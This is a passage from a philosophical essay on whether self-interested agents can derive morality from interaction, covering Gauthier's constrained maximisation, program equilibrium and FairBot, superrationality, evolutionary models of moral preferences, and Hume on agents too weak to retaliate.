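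The models with tags raise a harder problem for Binmore. A society needs some way to choose among equilibria, and "dark agents get 70" is one. This rule is easier to apply than the original position, it wastes nothing, and nobody gains by breaking it alone. Binmore can reply that humans find fair rules easier to agree on because of their history of sharing risks. That may be true, at least among people they regard as equals. Other agents would also need to coordinate their demands, but they would not have inherited this tendency to agree on fair rules.

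## Rational restraint between agents who can read each other

A fair division is of little use if either agent can take its share and then fail to do its part. Repetition and reputation discourage this as long as somebody will remember. Hobbes's Foole would break a promise once the other side has kept theirs, in cases where nobody will remember.

Hobbes replied to the Foole that someone who breaks a promise and happens to escape the consequences has still acted unreasonably, because they could not have counted on escaping. He also argued that people survive by having allies, and that no group of allies would knowingly admit a person who thinks it reasonable to cheat them. The Foole can join only if the others misjudge him. On this second argument, he risks exclusion even before he breaks a promise, because the others are reacting to the sort of agent he is. Hobbes still wanted a sovereign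 to punish promise-breakers, but David Gauthier thought that rational agents might manage without one if they could read each other well enough.

### The constrained maximiser

Rawls used the theory of rational choice to work out principles of justice. Gauthier had a more ambitious aim, to develop "moral theory as part of the theory of rational choice", as he put it in a 1983 lecture, *The Incompleat Egoist*. His fullest attempt, *Morals by Agreement*, belongs to contractarianism, the view that moral norms are those self-interested rational agents would agree to for mutual advantage. Gauthier's agents may not care about each other at all, so he cannot appeal to their kindness.

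A straightforward maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected payoff, given what it expects the others to do. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with those it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would have a higher payoff. It does its part in a joint plan if full compliance would give it something close to a fair share, and if it expects to do better by complying than it would if nobody cooperated. Otherwise, it behaves like a straightforward maximiser.

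Constrained maximisation is more than a patient strategy for repeated games. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that both kinds of agent may play tit for tat over many rounds, but only the constrained maximiser will also cooperate in a known last round, provided it expects its partner to be another constrained maximiser. The backward reasoning that destroys cooperation over exactly ten rounds therefore has no last-round defection to start from.

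In a single exchange with a cooperator, the constrained maximiser takes 2 when it could have had 3, but it gains access to exchanges that others deny to straightforward maximisers. If everyone's disposition were transparent, constrained maximisers would get 2 from each other, while straightforward maximisers would get 1 from everybody. After the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that people are not transparent, Gauthier assumed only that they are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty.

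### How well they must read each other

Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them trusts a straightforward maximiser by mistake and is exploited. In the running example:

1. A constrained maximiser that meets another gets 2 if they recognise each other and 1 if they do not, so it averages 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.
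2. If it meets a straightforward maximiser, it gets 0 if it is fooled and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1 − *q*.
3. Over all its meetings it averages 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.
4. A straightforward maximiser gets 3 when it fools a constrained one and 1 in every other meeting, so it averages 1 + 2*rq*.

Constraint pays if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*. Dividing by *rq* gives the condition

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*

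*p* must be more than 3 times *q* when half the population is constrained, and more than 11 times *q* when only one agent in ten is. Even if nearly everyone is constrained, *p* must be more than twice *q*. An agent that trusted everybody would have *p* = *q* = 1 when it met others like itself, so it could never meet the condition.

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2. Their ratio is 4, so constrained maximisers do better if they make up more than a third of the population. Below a third, straightforward maximisers do better, and constrained maximisers would have a reason to abandon constraint. Punishment presents a similar difficulty, since a group can maintain it more easily than a lone punisher can start it.

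These averages also hide differences between agents. If half the population is constrained, then on the same figures a constrained maximiser gets 1.3 and an ordinary straightforward maximiser gets 1.2. But an unusually good liar, who fools constrained maximisers 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, gets 1.4, and Gauthier's argument gives this liar no reason to reform. Gauthier answered that constrained maximisers have good reason to get better at telling the two kinds apart, which would raise *p*/*q*. They do, but straightforward maximisers have just as good a reason to get better at hiding.

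The evidence suggests that strangers are not very translucent to each other. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments on detecting lies and found that people believed about 61 per cent of true statements and 53 per cent of lies. If constrained maximisers had to rely on each other's word at those rates, *p* would be 0.61 × 0.61, or about 0.37, and *q* would be 0.53. People may do much better with friends and colleagues, but they will usually meet them again, so they have less need of Gauthier's theory.

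Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, points out that besides being good at reading others, each agent must know how well the others can read it, know that they know this, and so on. Otherwise an agent cannot tell whether its good disposition will affect how others treat it.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raises a more basic problem with the calculation above, which treats *r* as a fact about an agent's surroundings. That treatment fits a single newcomer who joins a population of agents that simply follow rules, but when two rational agents are both deciding what kind of agent to be, each one's best choice depends on the other's. Franssen concludes that both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

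In larger groups, recognising a straightforward maximiser may not be enough to exclude it from the benefits of cooperation. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes a three-person dilemma in which each person gets 2 if nobody cooperates. Two constrained maximisers can get 3 each by cooperating, so they do, even though they know that the third person, a straightforward maximiser, will contribute nothing and benefit from their contributions. Neither of the two can free-ride in the same way, because if one stopped cooperating, the other would expect only 1 from carrying on alone and would stop too.

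### The terms of the agreement

Gauthier also needed to say which joint plans are fair enough to deserve compliance. Suppose A and B can dig a channel that brings 90 litres of water a day, and neither can get any water alone. A could use all 90 litres but B could use only 45, and each values every litre it can use equally. Gauthier has each agent begin by claiming the most it could possibly get, so A claims 90 and B claims 45. Since they cannot both have what they claim, they must make concessions. Gauthier measures an agent's relative concession as

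(claim − result) / (claim − what it would have without an agreement)

If A and B took 45 litres each, A would concede half its claim and B would concede nothing. If A took 60 and B took 30, each would concede a third. Any other division of the 90 litres would make one of them concede more than a third. Gauthier's rule, which he called minimax relative concession, makes the larger concession as small as possible, so it selects 60 and 30.

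The rule has credible competitors. John Nash proposed that rational bargainers would maximise the product of their gains, which here means equal shares, because 45 × 45 is more than 60 × 30. If A expects Gauthier's division and B expects Nash's, their demands add up to 105 litres. Like Jack and Jill with their cake, two agents could both sincerely be willing to comply with a fair agreement and still fail to reach one.

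The result also depends on what each agent has before bargaining. Gauthier adapted a proviso from John Locke that bars agents from bringing to the bargain anything they gained by leaving others worse off than if the agents had been absent. He illustrated this with a society of masters and slaves. Forcing the slaves to work is a burden on the masters and painful for the slaves, so both would do better if the masters put away their whips and the slaves went on serving willingly. Gauthier argued that the slaves, once free, would have no reason to keep this bargain, because it had looked attractive to them only under threat of the whips.

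Self-interested agents may not accept this proviso. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes the dilemma. If contractarians rely on moral norms that exist before the agreement, it is unclear what the agreement contributes. If they put no limits on the starting point, the result may be what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier wanted to derive the proviso from rationality itself, arguing that rational agents would not willingly keep agreements that started from coercion. But if slaves can commit to refusing unfair terms, masters can commit to offering only unfair ones. Whether the slaves should hold out then depends on who is more likely to give in, which is the kind of contest the theory was supposed to replace.

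By 2013 Gauthier had given up the claim that morality could be derived from maximising. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argued that rational agents should cooperate to bring about an agreed Pareto-optimal outcome instead of each looking for its best reply to the others. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he no longer treated the choice of terms as a bargaining problem. He expressed each party's gain as a proportion of the most it could gain from cooperation, and selected the outcome in which the smallest proportion is as large as possible. In the water example, this method again recommends 60 litres for A and 30 for B, which gives each agent two thirds of its possible gain.

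The justification is very different, however. Hurley, in a review of Gauthier's *Rational Deliberation*, quotes him rejecting the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing". Gauthier thought it implausible that fully rational agents would forgo benefits that some of them could have enjoyed without making the rest worse off. The Foole can reply that he forgoes no such benefits. If A defects while B cooperates, A gets 3 and B gets 0, and this is Pareto-optimal too, since any change that helps B hurts A. Gauthier needed his principle of proportionate gain to rule this outcome out. In his 1986 theory, he tried to persuade the Foole on the Foole's own terms, but his later theory relies on a conception of rationality that the Foole has no evident reason to share. This makes it less useful for deriving ethics from the bare fact of interaction.

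### Acting on a useful disposition

Even if having a constrained disposition benefits an agent, it may not be rational to act on it when the time comes. In one philosopher's example, an eccentric offers a woman ten million dollars to press a button that will, for the next four hours, dispose her to tear out a handful of her hair whenever anyone shouts "Eureka!" She presses it, takes the money and goes home, where her roommate shouts the word. Acquiring the disposition was rational, but tearing out her hair hardly seems rational, because the money is already hers and never depended on whether she would do it.

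Sobel makes a similar point about desires. A person could reasonably want wealth even while certain that only people who do not want it ever get it. Losing the desire might benefit this person, but that does not make the desire irrational. By the same reasoning, a disposition can be beneficial to have without making the resulting actions rational.

Parfit's hitchhiker, a man stranded in the desert, is a better example for Gauthier's defenders. A driver who reads faces accurately will take him to town only if he will pay on arrival. Once in town he gains nothing by paying, but if he were the kind of person who would then refuse, the driver would have left him behind. His benefit therefore depends on what he will later do, as it does for constrained maximisers who recognise each other. So Gauthier could defend acting only on dispositions that bring a benefit because someone correctly foresees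 the action, rather than on every disposition that was worth acquiring. Critics can still object that once the hitchhiker is in town, keeping his money cannot undo the rescue.

McClennen tried to avoid the conflict through what he calls resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and then prefers to carry it out because it is the plan. It would still like the outcome in which it defects and its partner cooperates, if that outcome came about without its having to choose it. But when it chooses, it prefers the cooperative action, so it never acts against its preferences at the time. McClennen thinks that rational agents who know each other to be rational should choose this way, since they do better by it.

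Resolute choice gives a more natural picture of someone who keeps a promise than Gauthier's account does, because the person isn't struggling against a disposition he adopted earlier. But the Foole can ask why he should let his preferences about actions differ from his preferences about outcomes. McClennen answers that such preferences are useful and therefore rational. Sobel denies that inference, so resolute choice does not settle the dispute between them.

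Gauthier's late essays suggest another answer, which Hurley explains through friendship. A life with friends benefits a person, but only someone who acts for the sake of friends, and not for the benefit, can have such a life. Gauthier thought the same was true of morality. This would explain why an agent might be glad to have moral reasons. It would not show that an agent without them was making a mistake, and it abandons the idea that benefit is the source of every reason. (Some philosophers also complain that self-interest would be the wrong reason to behave morally, even if the argument worked.)

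### A bargain that nobody struck

No real society has ever calculated relative concessions. Hume objected to theories of an actual social contract, arguing that people are not bound by what their ancestors agreed to. Ronald Dworkin objected to the hypothetical version in 1975, arguing that an agreement nobody made is not an agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians such as Gauthier reply that the contract is a thought experiment for discovering what rationality requires of agents who could benefit from cooperating, and is not supposed to bind people as a signature would.

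This reply runs into trouble because people would have agreed to all sorts of things in different circumstances. Anyone might accept the eccentric's ten million dollars, but a person who never received the offer has no reason to tear out their hair on hearing "Eureka!" Gauthier has to explain why his imagined bargain matters to a rational agent when the eccentric's offer does not. In 2013 he answered that following the principles people would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Many people would find this attractive. But the agents in his theory may have any goals, and they need not want to live in something like a voluntary association.

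A more modest defence of Gauthier's rule is that if A and B both expect each other to follow it, they can go straight to the 60–30 division without wasting time and water on a quarrel. The rule then works as a convention of the kind Hume described. But a convention of equal shares would work just as well, and so would one that gave most of the water to whoever was taller. The agents' actual expectations of each other give them a reason to follow the rule, and the imaginary bargain plays no part.

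### Programs that read each other

One program can literally read another by taking its code as input. The philosopher Peter Danielson studied moral agents as simple programs in his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*. *Ethics, Prosperity and Society* (Hegde, Agarwal and Rao, 2020) credits him with coining the term "artificial morality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Danielson favoured reciprocal cooperation. Such an agent cooperates only if the other would cooperate in return but would defect if the agent defected.

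The second requirement makes a reciprocal cooperator defect against an agent that cooperates with everybody, which earns it 3. An agent that cooperated with every cooperator would get only 2 from the same encounter. The two do equally well against defectors and against reciprocal cooperators, so the reciprocal cooperator does at least as well overall. An agent designed purely for success therefore has a reason to exploit unconditional cooperators.

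Making cooperation conditional in this way can lead to a deadlock. If A will cooperate only if B will, and B only if A will, each has to wait for the other's result. The simplest solution is for each program to compare the other's code with its own, then cooperate if they are identical and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate and get 2 each. If B's owner replaces its copy with anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so neither owner gains by switching alone. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named a pair of programs with this property a program equilibrium.

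Under these rules, two agents can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma even if they will never meet again and neither is kind. The objection about acting on dispositions no longer applies, because the owner chooses a program once and the choice can't be revisited while the program runs. But relying on exact copies is fragile. If one programmer adds a blank line or renames a variable, two programs with the same purpose will defect against each other.

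Programs can avoid this by looking for a proof of what the other will do. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues described FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It might seem that two such programs would wait for each other for ever. They do not, thanks to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

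1. Let *S* be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If there were a proof of *S*, each program would find it, learn that the other cooperates, and cooperate. *S* would then be true.
3. The logical system that the programs use can itself prove step 2, that if *S* is provable then *S* is true.
4. Löb's theorem says that a system of this kind that can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*.
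5. So a proof of *S* exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The two programs can have quite different code, as long as each can reason about the other's. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because, if the logic is sound, there is no proof that the program will cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that a version of the result holds for programs that search only for proofs of limited length. Bárász and colleagues also designed a stricter program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits programs that always cooperate, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

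Using such methods outside a simple game is another matter. An agent must know that the code it has read is the code that will actually run. It must also be able to prove things about that code, which is very hard for large neural networks. (Enforceable contracts, which experimenters have offered to language models, do not depend on this kind of reading.)

A more general limitation is that programs can use the same methods to enforce bad terms. Suppose A's program checks whether B's program is the one that always cooperates with it. If it is, A's program defects at random one time in three and cooperates otherwise. If it isn't, A's program always defects. B's program makes the corresponding check on A's. A then averages 2.33 and B averages 1.33, the same lopsided payoffs that patient agents could sustain over many rounds. B's owner has no reason to switch, because any other program would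 get at most 1. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for program equilibrium, so programs that read each other can sustain roughly the same range of payoffs in a single meeting that patient agents can sustain in a long relationship.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If B's program always defects, A cannot get more than 1 with any program, and the same is true for B if A's program always defects.

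Being easy to read can even be a disadvantage. A's owner might be the first to publish a program, with no way to withdraw it, that cooperates just over half the time if B always cooperates, and never otherwise. If B accepts these terms, B gets slightly more than 1 and A gets nearly 2.5. If B refuses, B gets 1. If both owners rush to publish programs like this, the programs may defect against each other permanently. Readable code can solve the Foole's problem of keeping agreements without determining which agreement the programs will enforce.

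### Agents who reason alike

Two agents might also cooperate without inspecting each other, if each has reason to think the other reasons as it does. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. A superrational agent assumes that equally rational agents facing the same problem will reach the same answer, so it chooses the answer that would be best if they all chose it, which in the running example is to cooperate.

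Let *m* be the chance that B's choice matches A's, whichever choice A makes. An evidential decision theorist, who judges an action by how well things can be expected to go given that one performs it, would have A reason as follows:

- If A cooperates, B probably cooperates too. A expects 2*m*.
- If A defects, B probably defects too. A gets 1 with probability *m* and 3 with probability 1 − *m*, and so expects 3 − 2*m*.

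Cooperating is better if 2*m* > 3 − 2*m*, which means *m* > 3/4. If *m* is 80 per cent, A expects 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. If B is an exact replica of A, the figures are 2 and 1.

Causal decision theorists, who judge an action only by what it would cause, reject this. They argue that A's choice does not affect B's, so defecting is still dominant. If A cooperated, that would be evidence that B is cooperating too, but it would not cause B to cooperate.

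The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous. In the usual version, a person can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that the person would take only that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that each player in a prisoner's dilemma can be described as facing this choice. In the running example, the open box holds 1, and the closed box holds 2 if the other agent cooperates and nothing if it defects. Cooperating means taking only the closed box, and defecting means taking both. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 39 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent taking one.

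Even if the evidential argument is sound, it needs a strong correlation between the players' choices, and people's choices do not seem to be correlated strongly enough. Hofstadter asked twenty friends each to make a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that would count against all the others, with the same payoffs as in Axelrod's tournaments. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each cooperator faced another cooperator in 5 of 19 pairings, and each defector faced a cooperator in 6 of 19, so a player's own choice did not predict the others'. Identical and fraternal twins do cooperate with each other more often than strangers do, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing suggests that they reason from their similarity.

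Copies of the same program are better candidates. If two copies receive the same input and do not choose at random, they must make the same choice. But similarity helps most when the agents' positions are also alike. In the water example, A and B have different claims, so "do what I do" does not determine how they should divide the water.

Some writers extend the argument to agents that can never affect each other, such as civilisations too far apart to exchange signals. Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that an agent in a large enough universe should give some weight to the values of distant agents who reason similarly, because its doing so is evidence that they do the same. This is called acausal cooperation, and it does not require the agents to interact, even though the derivation of ethics began from interaction. It does require the evidential view or something like it, and good guesses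 about what distant agents want. The agents would also need a rule for how much weight to give each set of values.

Evidential reasoning also fails to answer the Foole, because he moves second. Once A has seen B keep its side of the agreement, A's choice is no longer evidence about B's. An evidential reasoner therefore breaks the promise, just as the Foole would. Supporters of updateless decision theory try to repair this by having A follow the policy it would have chosen before it knew what B did, which leads A to keep its promise. But real agents have no designated starting point from which to choose that policy, and if A may ignore some of what it has learned, its choice will depend on how much it ignores.

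## How moral motives could evolve from self-interest

Retaliation, reputation and the ability to read each other's code can lead purely self-interested agents to cooperate. But many people would return a customer's money even when no one is watching, and the original argument could be read as predicting such motives.

Economists study when selection would favour moral motives by separating what an agent wants from what makes it successful. An agent's preferences may be kind, selfish or spiteful, while its payoff is the number of offspring or imitators it has. Agents act on their preferences, and preferences spread if the resulting actions lead to high payoffs.

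### Relatives

Kin selection helps explain why people look after their families. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is what the helper gives up, *b* is what the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. Relatedness is 1 for identical twins, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

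In the running example, cooperation can spread among relatives only if *r* exceeds 1/2. Suppose a gene for cooperating is rare among defectors, and relatives play the exchange with each other. A carrier gets 2 if its relative is also a carrier, which has probability *r*, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2*r*. Defectors average 1. Full siblings, for whom *r* is 1/2, are therefore exactly on the borderline, and cousins would cooperate only if the benefit were more than eight times the cost.

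Hamilton's rule concerns behaviour, and a reflex can satisfy it. A reed warbler feeds whatever chick gapes in its nest, including a cuckoo. Human parents seem to have more than a reflex. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* distinguishes immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. The same distinction applies to parental love, which evolved because it helped copies of the parents' genes spread, even though a parent sitting up with a sick child is thinking about the child. Caring can therefore be sincere even if it evolved for its genetic benefits. But kin selection does not explain why anyone would care about strangers.

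### Emotions that others can see

The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can help people commit to actions that will later look unattractive. A blush may give away a lie, but Frank points out in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) that a reputation for blushing is a great advantage in situations that require trust.

Guilt can stop B from breaking a promise the way Hobbes's Foole would. If A can see that B would feel too guilty to break the promise, A performs first and each gets a payoff of 2 rather than 1.

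*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) describes how anger does the same for threats, by making people punish cheats however much it harms themselves. That can deter cheating, but when it fails, the angry person still ends up worse off for punishing the cheat. Frank's book opens with a massacre in the Hatfield–McCoy feud, and Prospect calls the murderers irrational and self-defeating.

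Frank's person of conscience resembles Gauthier's constrained maximiser, with a feeling in place of a reasoned disposition, and good liars threaten both. There is also a dispute about which games emotions can solve. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that they can commit people in assurance games such as the stag hunt, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. Plain kindness does badly in a one-off dilemma, even when everyone can see it, because a selfish partner still does best by defecting, which leaves the altruist with 0. Guilt about betraying cooperators does better, since it turns the dilemma into a stag hunt if both agents feel it.

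Evolution can even favour spite when people can see each other's motives. In *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, Alger (2022) gives an example in which two people fish the same lake, and each gains less from fishing the more the other does. If each maximises their own payoff, they get 16 each. Now suppose one of them is visibly spiteful and counts half of the other's payoff as a loss. The spiteful one fishes more, the other responds by fishing less, and they get about 16.02 and 14.98 respectively, so spite spreads. By Alger's formula, spite is stable when everyone counts a fifth of the other's payoff as a loss, and everyone then gets about 15.6. In teamwork, where one person's effort makes the other's more productive, the same process favours some altruism, because a visible altruist's hard work encourages the partner to work harder too.

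### Cooperating without checking the cost

People also pay attention to how others decide. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper inspires more trust than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) explain this with the envelope game in *Cooperate without looking*. In each round, player A receives an envelope containing the payoff A would get by defecting, which is usually small but occasionally large. A can look inside before deciding whether to cooperate. Player B sees whether A looked and what A did, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

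Suppose A earns 1 per round by cooperating and there is an 80 per cent chance of another round, so a lasting relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to A. If A defects, it earns 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 12 in the tenth. B gains 1 whenever A cooperates and loses 10 whenever A defects.

1. If A looks and finds 12, A will defect, because 12 is more than 5.
2. B would lose overall by dealing with an agent that defects one time in ten, so B leaves as soon as A looks.
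3. Since looking ends the relationship anyway, an A that looks might as well defect whatever it finds, for an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.
4. Never looking is worth 5, so A does not look.

B can trust an agent that doesn't look if the agent values the relationship more than the *average* temptation, but an agent that looks must value it more than the *largest* temptation. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Some populations came to cooperate without looking, but others settled on constant defection, which is always an equilibrium.

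In one variant, if A looks, it also learns how likely another round is. An agent that has learned not to look cooperates even when there will be no other round, like the trader on the empty street. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that authentic altruism is possible, since the trust it attracts can outweigh an occasional heavy loss. They also cite an experiment in which people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of someone who hesitated.

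However, an agent can ignore its own costs without caring about anybody else. Someone who cooperates out of rigid habit does not look at the costs either, and Hoffman and colleagues apply the same model to taboos. They also assume that A cannot look in secret. They think this is more realistic than Frank's assumption that someone in love today cannot defect tomorrow, but they accept that the existing evidence fits both theories.

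### Acting as one would have everyone act

Motives may not need to be visible at all. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences selection would favour if nobody could observe anyone else's. They allowed almost any preferences, including altruism, envy and blind commitment to a single action. The preferences that stood out combine self-interest with a concern for what would happen if everyone acted alike:

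*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *k*) · π(*x*, *y*) + *k* · π(*x*, *x*)

Here π(*x*, *y*) is the agent's payoff from doing *x* when the other does *y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is what it would get if the other did *x* too. The weight *k* is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with *k* = 0 is purely self-interested, while one with *k* = 1 follows something like Kant's principle of acting only on rules you could will everyone to follow.

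In the running example, A values its options like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2(1 − *k*) + 2*k* = 2 | 0(1 − *k*) + 2*k* = 2*k* |
| **A defects** | 3(1 − *k*) + 1*k* = 3 − 2*k* | 1(1 − *k*) + 1*k* = 1 |

Cooperating is better by 2*k* − 1 in both columns. A therefore cooperates whenever *k* is above 1/2, whatever B does.

Selection favours the *k* that equals the degree to which like meets like, which Alger and Weibull call the index of assortativity, σ. For a rare type of agent, σ is the chance of meeting another of its own type. It is 0 if agents meet at random. The argument has four steps:

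1. Nearly everyone does *x*, and a few newcomers with different preferences do *y*.
2. The residents almost always meet each other, so they average π(*x*, *x*).
3. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ, so it averages (1 − σ) · π(*y*, *x*) + σ · π(*y*, *y*).
4. The expression in step 3 is exactly how a resident with *k* = σ values *y*. If *x* is that resident's single best choice, then *y* earns the newcomers less than *x* earns the residents.

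The residents already do what would work best for a newcomer, so no newcomer can do better. This is also why the threshold of 1/2 matches Hamilton's, with relatedness as a special case of σ.

Selection acts on behaviour, however, so it cannot distinguish between preferences that lead to the same action. If σ is 0.8 in the running example, agents with *k* = 0.8 cooperate, but so do agents that value a partner's gains at more than half their own and agents that cooperate by reflex. If σ is 0.3, self-interested and slightly moral agents all defect, so neither kind displaces the other.

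This preference is also not quite a moral motive in the sense of caring about others for their own sake, because the formula contains only the agent's own payoffs, actual and hypothetical. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with two people who reach a narrow doorway. Going first is worth 2 and going second is worth 1, but both get 0 if they both push ahead or both hang back. In a country where everyone pushes ahead, a visitor with *k* = 1 tosses a coin, since that would give the best average if everybody did it. A selfish visitor always hangs back, because 1 is better than 0. The locals average 1 with the moral visitor and 2 with the selfish one, so they would rather meet the selfish one.

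The theorem also assumes that each agent is equally likely to be in either role. If two people are equally likely to be the richer one, and extra money matters less the more one has, an agent with *k* = 1 that turns out to be richer gives away half the difference. The result does not extend to someone who was certain to be richer.

The evidence that people have such preferences is limited. Alger and Weibull cite a 1990 experiment in which individual moral standards explained behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma better than altruism did. But *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that if payoffs are only money, the theory cannot explain several regularities that experimenters have found.

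### Who meets whom

The theory predicts morality only where individuals tend to interact with others who share their values. Siblings are the simplest case. If each child takes its values from one parent or the other at random, a child with a rare value has an even chance of sharing it with a sibling, so σ is 1/2. This holds whether the child gets its values through genes or upbringing.

Alger and Weibull also consider business students who form partnerships after graduating. Suppose a teacher's new ideas about ethics influence 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all partnerships are between classmates. A student with the new ideas then has a partner who shares them with probability 0.5 × 39/99, or about 0.2. When σ is 0.2, selection favours cooperation only if the benefit is more than about five times the cost, so selection would not favour cooperation in the running example.

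If people can tell which group others belong to, selection should favour some morality within the group and none towards outsiders. This is because a new motive starts within one group, so its carriers never meet each other when dealing with outsiders. By the same reasoning, one person could be quite moral within the family and selfish in an anonymous market.

Evolution favours self-interest when motives are hidden and agents meet at random. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) reached this result in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, and it follows from Alger and Weibull's theorem when σ is 0. A caring agent gives up payoff to help others, but nobody can recognise it and treat it better, and it is no more likely than others to meet a caring partner.

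This changes when agents can choose their partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), agents that favour their own kind and make the most of their dealings with each other prevail, even if motives are hidden. In stable populations, agents sort themselves completely by visible labels. The result is more encouraging for cooperation than for impartial ethics, since the agents that prevail favour their own kind.

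DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton object in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that such models artificially restrict agents to equilibria of their own preferences. An agent without a conscience might get the benefits of one if it could commit directly to a strategy.

### Evolved and designed agents

Humans partly meet the conditions for evolved morality. They grow up among relatives, and they deal disproportionately with people who share their language, religion or profession. Their emotions often show, although they are poor at detecting strangers' lies. The theory therefore predicts moral motives that are real but limited, and stronger towards family and group than towards strangers. This prediction seems about right, but it only weakly supports the theory because kin selection and competition between groups predict similar favouritism.

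None of these conditions need hold for an agent that people design. According to *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, an essay on AI alignment, evolved agents are likely to be self-interested, but constructed agents could have any goals their makers chose. A developer could set *k* = 1 for a program that only meets strangers, or *k* = 0 for one that only meets its own copies.

Selection matters again if developers keep whichever versions of a program score highest, but the result depends on which opponents those versions play. In the running example, a version that always cooperates outscores one that always defects when each plays copies of itself, but not when both play a fixed set of opponents that do not react to them. Developers could therefore select for cooperation or defection without intending to.

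Visible signs of motive are also less reliable in software. A person who works out whether a favour is in their interest tends to hesitate, and may blush or stammer. A program could make the same calculation and still answer as quickly as one that had not, and its developers could train it to express guilt that has no effect on what it does.

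## Agents too weak to bargain or retaliate

An agent that doesn't care about others can still have reason to treat them well, as long as they can help it, hurt it or complain to somebody who can. Some agents can do none of these things. In *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make their resentment felt. He thought that "the laws of humanity" would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever their masters wanted.

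Hume's reason is that rules of justice exist because they are useful to society. They would have no point if everyone had plenty, and they lapse in a famine or a shipwreck, when keeping them would no longer save anybody. He thinks they would also be useless between the creatures and their masters, since the masters suffer no inconvenience from doing as they please. The creatures would find such rules very useful, and Hume can ignore this benefit only because he does not count them as members of the society, which he says "supposes a degree of equality". Yet, as *Hume on Resentment* points out, he describes their position in terms that seem social, such as command, obedience and possession.

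Hume says that animals are plainly in this position. He adds that European colonists were tempted to imagine themselves so superior to "barbarous Indians" that they threw off justice and even humanity. This example shows two weaknesses in relying on compassion to protect the weak, as Hume does. The strong decide for themselves who is too weak to count, and they may be wrong. Compassion may also fail just when the weak have no other protection. Hume's laws of humanity would not move an agent without compassion, so a derivation of ethics from interaction alone would have to supply that motive.

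### Big and Little

The philosopher who devised the "Eureka!" example also imagines two men, Big and Little. Each can create one happy day for himself or two for the other, so, as in the running example, each gets two if both give and one if neither does. But Big can also burn Little alive, which would give him three happy days. Big cares only about himself and would get only two from cooperating, so he burns Little.

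Burning Little also ends their dealings, which matters if they would otherwise have continued. Suppose that Little gives Big *x* happy days whenever they cooperate, and that there is a chance *w* of another round each time. Cooperating is worth *x*/(1 − *w*) to Big in total. Burning Little is worth 3 now, plus the 1 that Big can make for himself in each later round, or 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good if *w* ≥ (3 − *x*)/2:

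| Happy days Little gives per round | Chance of another round needed to protect him |
|---|---|
| 3 | none |
| 2 | 50 per cent |
| 1.5 | 75 per cent |
| 1.1 | 95 per cent |
| 1 or less | no chance is high enough |

If Little can give Big one happy day or less, Big gains nothing by dealing with him, and would burn him for anything better than the one happy day Big can make alone. Burning a Little this useless gains Big two happy days, so Little could still be safe if he could fight back and Big expected to lose more than two in the struggle. Little's suffering does not affect any of these calculations, so a machine that felt nothing would be safer than Little if it had more to offer.

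Gauthier's proviso against gaining at others' expense does not protect a weak agent who has nothing to offer. It restrains only agents who intend to cooperate with each other, and a strong agent has no reason to cooperate with someone who is useless to it.

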